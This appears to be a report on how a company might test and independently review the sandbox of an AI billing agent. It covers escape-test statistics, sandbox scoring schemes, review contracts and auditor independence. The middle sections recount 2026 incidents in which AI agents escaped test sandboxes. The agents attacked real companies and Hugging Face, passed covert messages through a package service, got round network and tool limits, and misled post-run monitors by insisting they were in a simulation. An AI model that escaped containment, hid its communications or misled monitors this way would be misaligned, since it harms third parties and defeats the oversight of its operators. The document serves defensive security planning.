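If the billing agent performs 200 tasks a day, a fault that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs will appear about once every 50 days. A test of 1,000 runs equals five days of work and would probably miss it. At a dollar a run, 30,000 runs would cost about $30,000, which might be acceptable to a bank but too much for a small company.

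An open internet connection belongs in the first row. If the connection is always open, one attempt on the right port and protocol reveals it, whereas an engineer watching the agent do ordinary work may wait months for the agent to use it. This is the main reason to test connections directly instead of inferring from the agent's good behaviour that they are closed.

The calculation also shows that the benchmark's zeros are weak evidence. Levels 4 and 5 have five scenarios in total, and each model made about 25 attempts at them. No success in 25 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to 11%. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the security company's offensive agents has escaped so far. That is good news, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the result rules out a fault that appears in 1 run in 100 or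 1 in 10,000.

Real runs are rarely independent, which usually makes the evidence weaker than it appears in the table. A model given the same prompt 300 times may try much the same thing each time. Runs can also be too short. In one SandboxEscapeBench scenario, the successful runs all used a similar amount of computation, so runs that stopped earlier would probably have failed however many times they were repeated. Similarly, Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that a sandbox that has survived short coding sessions hasn't been tested against an agent that can spend an hour looking for gaps.

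### How long a passed test stays valid

A configuration check is valid only until something changes, and the provider may change something without telling the company. The checks take little effort, so the company can keep them in a script and run the main ones whenever a sandbox starts. It should run the full set after any change to the settings, the sandbox image, the allowlist, the broker or the provider's product.

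An escape test can become outdated even if the sandbox doesn't change. In about two months, the strongest models on SandboxEscapeBench went from no successes at the two hardest levels to solving every scenario. Some of the improvement may have come from the 40-fold increase in the token limit, but that should give the company little reassurance, because an agent in real use may also get a better model and more time.

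Each escape-test result should therefore record the model, its token limit, the engine version, the settings and the date. The company should repeat the test when any of the first four changes, and after every published flaw in the engine. Even without such a change, the result becomes outdated, because an attacker can use a stronger model than the company's own to write code or instructions that end up in the sandbox. One benchmark can't establish an exact interval, but testing every three months seems reasonable for a sandbox that holds valuable access.

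Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who examined the escape of OpenAI's agents doubt that stronger security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. An escape test that finds no way out is therefore a poor reason to give the billing agent a broader cloud role than it needs.

### Proposals for a public sandbox score

A procurement officer can't run these tests on 20 products before choosing one. Whiteley (2026) writes in the headline of an opinion piece, *The AI escape is a red herring*, that the real problem is that "we can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one". Several groups have proposed public scores to help with this.

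The most detailed kind of result is a profile, which scores each layer of a sandbox separately. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, scores 26 products on seven layers, such as compute isolation, network limits and credentials. Each layer gets up to four points for how hard it is to bypass and up to three for how finely the customer can control it. E2B gets all four points for the strength of its compute isolation but only one for credentials, so a buyer can see what to add, which a single average would have hidden.

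The scores are still awaiting community review, and they partly reflect a product's design. Full marks for strength mean that there is no means of attack, but E2B uses Firecracker, and Vercel confirmed an escape from its own Firecracker-based sandbox in October. georgebuilds also scores two products used together by taking the higher mark on each layer, which is valid only if the company connects them properly.

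Adversa AI, a security company, scores agents on their documented default settings and gives no credit for protections that customers have to switch on. This method rewards suppliers for safe defaults, which is useful because many customers never change them. But it can underrate a product that the billing company would configure carefully, and it depends on the documentation being accurate.

LatticeFlow AI's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* does examine an individual customer's settings. It gives an environment 1 if the customer has restricted outbound traffic and 0 if not. LatticeFlow states that the check reads the configuration and doesn't test whether the restriction works. The sandbox that Pluto examined would have scored 1, even with its six extra hosts. A sandbox whose allowlist included a public file-sharing site would presumably score 1 too.

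LatticeFlow's related score for isolation automatically gives full marks to every environment in Anthropic's cloud, because Anthropic enforces the boundary. For a self-hosted environment, the program returns an error, because nobody can verify the isolation without a penetration test. The score doesn't test the boundary in either case, though Anthropic's may well be stronger.

*Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (Han et al., July 2026) proposes a common set of tests for agents, including tests of execution isolation, that produces a numerical rating. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it. Agreed methods would at least make two suppliers' results comparable, which they seldom are now.

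Another weakness of public tests is that suppliers can fix only what the tests measure and leave similar faults alone. AISI keeps some of its escape scenarios private, partly to protect the integrity of its evaluations. A scoring body could do the same, but buyers would then have to trust results they couldn't reproduce.

A good score would include a separate result for each layer, the version and settings tested, and an expiry date. The billing company could use it to narrow 20 suppliers to three, which its own engineers could then test.

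## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about each kind of review

In 2026 several organisations found that AI agents they were testing had attacked or misused real systems. Their published accounts are detailed enough to judge which reviews might have caught each fault. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a coding agent would misbehave. But the faults in the sandboxes were often ordinary, such as an open internet connection or a credential shared by many agents, and the billing company could easily have the same ones.

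### Irregular's test environment

Irregular is a security company that tests unreleased models for AI developers. In its capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during these challenges, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

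Anthropic discovered this only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in six runs.

In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same domain name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected companies before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

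The search had also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits this scan with finding the incidents, but Anthropic already knew about all four before the scan began.

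No published account describes anyone testing the connection before the runs started. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand, monitor the logs live, and read more transcripts or network logs afterwards. Checking the routes would have taken by far the least effort, since an engineer could probably have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the environment.

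A reviewer who read the transcripts of 1,000 randomly chosen runs, out of 141,006, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six affected runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and the model usually went wrong late in the run, after hundreds of turns. The transcripts were also full of attacks that the models were supposed to make, so a monitor that flagged all suspicious behaviour would have flagged nearly everything.

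It's less clear whether a questionnaire would have helped. Anthropic says neither company knew about the misconfiguration, so Irregular might have given a wrong answer in good faith, as an AWS employee could have done about sandbox mode. But Irregular says some of its evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, and it now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each setup with customers. If Anthropic had asked the engineer who built these environments whether the machines in them could reach the internet, it might have got the right answer. A standard questionnaire about Irregular's security would not have included that question.

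Irregular was also short of time, since it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. It had checked whether its fictional company's name belonged to a real one, but missed a little-known domain. It now wants to repeat such checks before each run, because somebody can register a matching name at any time.

Other developers used the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. In a statement included in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a letter to Meta, the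 Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own part in the incident, including how it approves tests with reduced safeguards.

At least three large AI developers relied on the same supplier, and apparently none of them found the open connection until Anthropic checked in July. The billing company shouldn't assume that a sandbox with famous customers has been carefully tested, because each customer may be assuming that another one did it. Irregular's expertise didn't solve this problem. The developers had hired it to examine their models, and it couldn't be the external reviewer of a sandbox that it built and ran.

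Irregular attributes the fault to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one. Anthropic's account seems more likely because it describes three quite different tasks. Switching off one scenario would not fix the fault if the others had the same open connection.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

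Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they said they believed. A log of outbound connections avoids this problem because it records where the traffic went, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

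### OpenAI's package service and Hugging Face

The escape at OpenAI began in isolated containers where the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Agents could install packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, the network controls stopped it, so the environment would have passed a configuration check that tried only direct connections.

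Agents got out through Artifactory instead, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published later.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages on the service and cases of forbidden internet access |
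| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the internal network | On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |
| 5–7 July | Failed in early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service | Rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential, blocked the known weak points, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
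| 8 July | Reached the internet again, using a new flaw in Artifactory | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

At Hugging Face the agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

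Some of the faults took no unusual skill to find. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which let agents save files on the service as well as download packages. In May, agents began leaving each other notes there, without exploiting any flaw. An engineer could have discovered the write access by reading the credential's permissions or trying to save a harmless file. The billing company's scope already says that its agent can download approved packages from the mirror and do nothing else. OpenAI's service would not have met that requirement.

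The repair in July had a similar gap. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, but agents could still create folders on the rebuilt service and used the folder names to carry messages. The service also issued year-long access tokens to agents that had not logged in. Anyone who retested only the route to the internet on 6 July might have been reassured, because three attempts to use it that day failed. Checking everything the agents could do on the service would have been more useful.

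The flaws that gave agents a way out were harder to find. JFrog apparently didn't know about them, so OpenAI couldn't have found them by checking its version of JFrog's software against a list of known problems. But on 19 July agents also used a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from a container to its host, and a review of the host's software versions could have caught that flaw. OpenAI later required all workloads in this research environment to run in microVMs.

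The tasks also made trouble more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A normal security review wouldn't cover whether an agent can finish its work, so the billing company would have to check this separately, as Anthropic's outside testers now do.

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June. Staff investigated and correctly concluded that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. The technical report doesn't say what happened to the team's observation in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that agents were communicating. Either nobody had passed the information on, or its importance had been lost along the way. A supplier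 in this position could truthfully answer "yes" if a questionnaire asked whether it monitors its sandboxes and investigates alerts.

### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's plan starts with its research infrastructure, where high-risk code must run inside virtual machines. Network limits apply at the sandbox and separately at the cluster, the larger group of machines around it, so if one set fails, the other should still hold. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these sandboxes can reach, and wants to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. It has removed Artifactory from this research environment.

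OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly and check that the controls still work. It intends to make this testing continuous. That would help when several unrelated changes over days or weeks combine to open a gap, a problem the company describes in the report.

OpenAI also aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Previously, it read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble mainly when they were writing code for its staff, and less in research runs. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

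This last rule may be the most useful part of the plan. It requires staff to have a good reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed one to stop it. Under the plan, OpenAI will also decide in advance who can stop a run, isolate a system or approve its return to service. That could have prevented the hasty resumption on 7 July, although the people in charge might still have approved it if they didn't know about the messages.

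OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitoring may do worse on an attack that looks different. OpenAI is also still building parts of its plan, such as a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, while METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. But the plan relies on the company's own staff and models for routine testing of the sandbox. They can test much more often than an outside firm could, but they have the usual blind spots of an internal team.

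### A customer's exposed application on Modal

The Hugging Face attack also passed through Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. One of Modal's customers was running a copy of CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, and anyone on the internet could use that copy without logging in. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents exploited it to take full control of the customer's container. Agents then used the container to relay traffic and attack Hugging Face.

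Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI also reports that the agents stayed inside that customer's container. This is only modest evidence that Modal's isolation is strong, because the agents already had a useful base in the container and may have had little reason to try to get further into Modal's systems.

A buyer could have read every certificate Modal holds, or paid a specialist to attack its isolation, without learning of this customer's mistake. The customer could have found the missing login by opening the application's address in a private browser window. A strict egress allowlist might also have limited the damage, because the agents needed the container to contact outside services.

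The billing company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its agent starts a web server to preview an invoice page, and the sandbox gives the page a public address. A stranger could then get in through the preview, even if the egress rules are perfect. The scope for the billing agent covers connections that leave the sandbox and connections to the control plane, but it should also include connections coming in from the internet.

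### The AI Security Institute's deliberate internet access

In the incident at AISI, the sandbox worked as its operators intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking challenges in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work roughly as a human attacker would.

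In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert.

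A configuration check would have confirmed that internet access was open, as approved. The mistake was in the approval, because AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it presumably could have restricted this one.

Even an outside expert might not have objected. AISI says such settings were common in evaluations of advanced models, so a reviewer from the same field could have regarded them as normal. AISI had also published its own guidance on sandboxing, but knowing the right method was evidently not enough without a date or event that prompted someone to revisit the decision.

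A new model should be one such event. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

The instructions were also incomplete. They named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, and AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on whether a model follows the rules.

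AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff had responded very differently a month earlier, which shows how much the value of an alert depends on the response.

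The detection was partly luck, however, because the agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. Ordinary visits to GitHub would have looked much less suspicious. An allowlist might not have stopped the worst behaviour, because a coding agent often needs GitHub and many companies would allow it. The billing agent would be safer if it could reach GitHub only through its broker.

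### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

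In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

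Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A careful lawyer or procurement officer could have spotted that gap as easily as an engineer. The harder problem was that no reviewer could have anticipated everything an agent might find on random pages. Blocking all form submissions, or testing on copies of websites, would have been safer than trying to list every forbidden action.

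A configuration check might have found the problem with the fetch tool if the tester had tried indirect links as well as forbidden addresses. It couldn't have shown whether Claude would send a false tip, because that depended on the model's behaviour. A trial on dummy websites with forms might have shown that.

Monitoring designed for the earlier cases could also miss these. The classifier that Anthropic described in August looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, but here Claude was supposed to be online. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

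### What each review could have found

The marks in the table are inferences from the published accounts, made in hindsight. They assume that competent people carried out each review on the sandbox involved before the incident. For a sandbox that an organisation runs itself, the questionnaire column assumes that its own staff answered the questions. Internal approval means reading documents and questioning staff, without testing. Live monitoring can't find a fault in advance, so its marks show whether it could have caught an agent using the fault in time to limit the harm.

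| Incident and fault | Questionnaire | Internal approval | Configuration check | External review | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular: open internet connection | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| OpenAI: shared credential that let agents write to the package service | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| OpenAI: unknown flaws in the package service | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
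| OpenAI: staff let a suspicious run continue | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Modal's customer: application open without a login | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| AISI: open internet access based on an outdated risk judgement | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Anthropic: gaps in instructions and tool limits | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

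An outside auditor might well have missed the unknown flaws in Artifactory, but a good one would have asked why so many workloads shared a credential, why agents could write to a package service at all, and what else that service could reach. Those questions could have led OpenAI to restrict the service before anyone knew about the flaws, and an agent that exploited one would have been able to reach fewer systems. An experienced internal engineer could have asked the same questions, given the time and the authority to insist on answers.

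Live monitoring is rated "unlikely" for the run that OpenAI's staff allowed to continue, because it had already raised the alarm. A drill, such as triggering a realistic alert to see whether anyone stops the agent, might have exposed the weakness in how staff responded. The test of the stop control shows only that the control works, so a drill like this would be a natural addition.

The table probably overstates the value of configuration checks relative to external review. These incidents came to light because agents did something noticeable, usually after going through an opening people had left. A flaw in a provider's isolation engine can sit unused for years and never appear in an incident report. The flaw behind the Vercel escape came to light because the company paid outsiders to look for it, and no customer could have found it by checking their own settings.

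## Commissioning an external review and judging its independence

The billing company could bring in outsiders through a bounty like Vercel's. It could also commission a penetration test, a source-code audit, or a review of its architecture and configuration, or look for a supplier with a formal certification. These options suit different questions, so the company should decide what it wants to know before asking for quotes. No one can price a question as broad as "Is the sandbox secure?", but a specialist could price "Could a misled agent use our credential broker to change the wrong repository?" and answer it mostly from the company's own systems.

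### What each kind of review finds

The prices below are rough planning estimates. Those for the first three reviews are based on a rate of $1,500 to $2,500 per person per day. Specialists in virtual machines may charge much more.

| Review | Access the reviewers need | Typical length | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Test accounts, dummy data and the provider's written permission | Two people for two weeks | $30,000–$50,000 |
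| Source-code audit | The code, build instructions and an engineer who can explain them | Two people for four to eight weeks | $60,000–$200,000 |
| Architecture and configuration review | Diagrams, exported settings, read-only accounts and interviews | One person for one to two weeks | $7,500–$25,000 |
| Standing bug bounty | A product that outsiders may attack, and staff to check their reports | No end date | Rewards, plus the time of the staff who check reports |
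| Formal certification | Policies, records and staff | Several months, including preparation | Tens of thousands of dollars or more, usually paid by the supplier |

Penetration testers are good at combining small weaknesses, such as a readable token and an open port, into a serious one. Their report should explain how to reproduce each finding, and list the attacks that failed and the hours spent on each part of the sandbox. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether a report has few findings because the sandbox is strong or because the test was rushed.

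A source-code audit can find flaws that ordinary use would never trigger. An outside auditor found one by hand in Cloud Hypervisor. The billing company can commission an audit of its own credential broker, but it can have the isolation engine audited only if the code is open source or the provider agrees. The auditor should report which exact version was reviewed, which files nobody read, and whether the hosted service runs the same code.

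An architecture and configuration review examines how the parts fit together. It could have caught the shared credential at OpenAI. The report should list every setting that differs from the approved scope and include a diagram of the system as the reviewer found it, which may differ from the documentation. This type of review is the cheapest of the three to commission, but it won't reveal an unknown flaw in the engine.

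A public bounty attracts more people than any company could hire, and it continues after a penetration test would have ended. But participants choose where to look, so a year without reports may mean that nobody was interested. They also won't see the billing company's private settings. A buyer should ask the provider how many people took part, what they attacked and how quickly the provider fixed serious reports.

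Certification compares an organisation with a published standard. The certification report should state its exact scope, the evidence examined and any exceptions. After the accusations against Delve, a buyer should also check that the report is genuine.

For the billing agent, an architecture and configuration review followed by a penetration test would make sense. The company can ask the provider for its latest code audit and bounty record instead of paying to repeat them. It should also run its own configuration checks first, so that it doesn't pay a specialist $2,500 to find an open internet connection.

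Another objection to external review is that skilled reviewers are scarce. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on advanced AI, says that most expertise in the safety of such systems is inside the companies that build them. This matters a lot when investigating why a model misbehaved, but less when reviewing the broker and the egress filter, because many security firms employ people who know cloud permissions and networks. People who can find new flaws in a virtual machine are much rarer, so a buyer should ask who will do the work and what they have found before.

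### A model scope for the billing agent

The contract below covers 28 days of work, which would cost $42,000 to $70,000 at the same rates.

| Term | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a misled agent, or someone controlling its code, reach anything outside the approved scope or misuse its credentials? |
| Included | The ten connections in the company's scope, plus connections coming in from the internet |
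| Excluded | Side channels, other customers' sandboxes and the quality of the agent's code |
| Version | The engine, sandbox image, allowlist, broker rules and model in use on the first day |
| Access | Two customer accounts, read-only access to settings, the broker's source code, dummy secrets and made-up billing records |
| Permission | Written consent from the sandbox provider, cloud host and model supplier |
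| Stop rule | Testers stop and phone a named person if they reach a real system or another customer's data |
| Effort | Five days for architecture and configuration, 20 for testing and three for retesting |
| Urgent findings | Testers report these within 24 hours to the security team and the executive who will decide on production access |
| Report | Findings, failed attacks, hours spent on each connection, and anything the testers couldn't examine |
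| Handover | Testers give the company scripts for every check that it can safely repeat |
| Retesting | Within 30 days of a fix, the same testers repeat the attack and try close variations |
| Publication | After 90 days, testers may publish their scope, methods and conclusions. The company may remove secrets, personal data and details of unfixed flaws, but the report marks each removal and says whether a conclusion depends on it |
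| Payment | The company pays the full fee whatever the result |
| Expiry | The conclusions lapse after 12 months, or sooner if anything in the version row changes |

The retest includes variations because a narrow repair can leave a similar route open, as happened with OpenAI's rebuilt package service. The sandbox provider also needs to agree to the publication terms before work starts, because a provider that allows testing may still refuse to let customers publish flaws in its service.

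Any review describes a sandbox at one point in time, and some later changes will be too small to justify calling the testers back. The company can rerun the testers' scripts instead, and pay for new outside work only where a result differs or a change adds something the scripts don't cover.

Reviewers can also leak what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. The billing company can reduce this risk by keeping the test evidence on its own systems and agreeing on a date for deleting copies. It should also examine any test environment the outside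 reviewer supplies, since the environment that failed was Irregular's.

### Five tests of independence

A reviewer from outside a company may still depend on the people under review. Five questions help distinguish the ways this can happen.

| Question | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The team under review picks a firm it likes | Someone with no stake in the launch picks |
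| Who pays? | The supplier pays, and may buy other services from the same firm | A separate budget or a pooled fund pays |
| Who sets the scope? | The team under review decides what is off limits | The reviewer can add tests and must report any refusal |
| Who controls publication? | The company can veto the report | The company can remove only agreed kinds of detail |
| Who loses if the finding is bad? | The reviewer may lose its next contract | The reviewer's pay and future work don't depend on the result |

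The billing company does fairly well on the last question when it tests the provider's side of the sandbox, because it would suffer if it believed a false pass. It does worse when it tests its own side, because the billing manager wants the agent running, so somebody else should choose the audit firm and receive its report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's own arrangements is weak on financial independence. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay to have Accenture evaluators inside the company, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government money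 would be better but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so the contract has to specify both.

Publication rights can turn out better or worse in practice than they look on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the conclusions didn't change. But the review was based solely on Anthropic's own report, so there was less confidential evidence to remove.

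For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This right is valuable because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

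### The Indian auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows how much the way auditors are chosen and paid can matter. Factories there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator tried another system for two years.

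The new system covered 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each was randomly assigned an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Separate technical staff did back-checks, returning to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but according to the back-checks, about 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

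Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect.

Gujarat's old system closely resembles a SOC 2 audit, in which the supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm. Accountants may not mislead their readers as often as Gujarat's auditors did, because professional rules, licences and the risk of lawsuits differ. But the result is a good reason to have someone repeat part of the audit.

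Repeating a sandbox test is straightforward when the fault is an open connection, but much harder when testers are looking for an unknown flaw, because two honest testers can both miss it. Gujarat's auditors mostly needed to report what their instruments showed, whereas an escape test also depends on the tester's skill. The Gujarat experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether an outsider would find more than a capable internal team.

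The billing company could still back-check the review by asking another engineer to repeat a random tenth of the tests that the sandbox passed, or by planting a harmless fault in the test copy to see whether the reviewers report it. The reviewers should know in advance that either might happen, because the back-checks in Gujarat could influence auditors only if the auditors expected them.

### Rules that require independent assessors

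Some governments no longer let organisations vouch for themselves. But their rules differ in how far away an assessor has to be.

| Rules | Who they cover | Who may assess |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls | Mainly US government systems | Impartial people inside or outside the organisation |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that US government agencies use | An accredited outside firm, which the cloud provider normally hires |
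| CMMC | US defence contractors | The contractor, an outside firm or the government, depending on the level |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Independent staff or outsiders, with stricter rules for the most demanding tests |

NIST's catalogue comes closest to answering whether an internal review can be enough. Its standard set of controls includes independent assessors for systems whose failure would do moderate or serious damage. These assessors may belong to the same organisation, but they can't have built or run the system, and they can't assess their own work. Where the damage would be serious, the set also includes an independent penetration test. An internal security team could therefore qualify if it had no part in building or running the billing agent's sandbox. A procurement team might also be impartial, but it would still have to carry out the assessment.

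FedRAMP's established route requires an outside assessment every year, including a penetration test. Since 2025 the programme has been developing another route, 20x, in which providers supply automated, repeated evidence that their controls work and independent assessors verify it. This should help when reviews go out of date quickly. But repeating a badly chosen check doesn't make it useful, so assessors have to examine what the evidence measures.

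The US defence department turned to outside certification because self-assessment had worked poorly. Contractors had judged their own compliance with 110 security requirements, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that those it examined weren't applying the required controls consistently. The department's certification programme, CMMC, began appearing in contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mainly with self-assessments. The next phase, in which many contracts will require a certificate from an outside assessor, is scheduled to start on 10 November 2026.

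The department estimated that a small contractor would spend about $105,000 on the outside assessment and related work over three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. The inspector general's findings are decent evidence against trusting contractors' own answers, but they don't show that certified contractors will suffer fewer breaches or that an outside assessment is worth the extra $68,000. Contractors still choose and pay their assessors, although CMMC's conflict-of-interest rules limit when firms can assess companies they have recently advised.

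DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. Financial firms other than the smallest must test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year, and may use their own staff if those staff are independent. Regulators also select some firms for threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attackers on live systems. These tests normally happen at least every three years, and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Firms may use approved internal testers but must use external testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use external testers.

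Regulators approve the scope of these tests, so a bank can't quietly leave out its weakest system. DORA also allows several firms to share a test of a common supplier, with one firm directing it. Customers of a sandbox provider could similarly split the cost of testing the provider's side.

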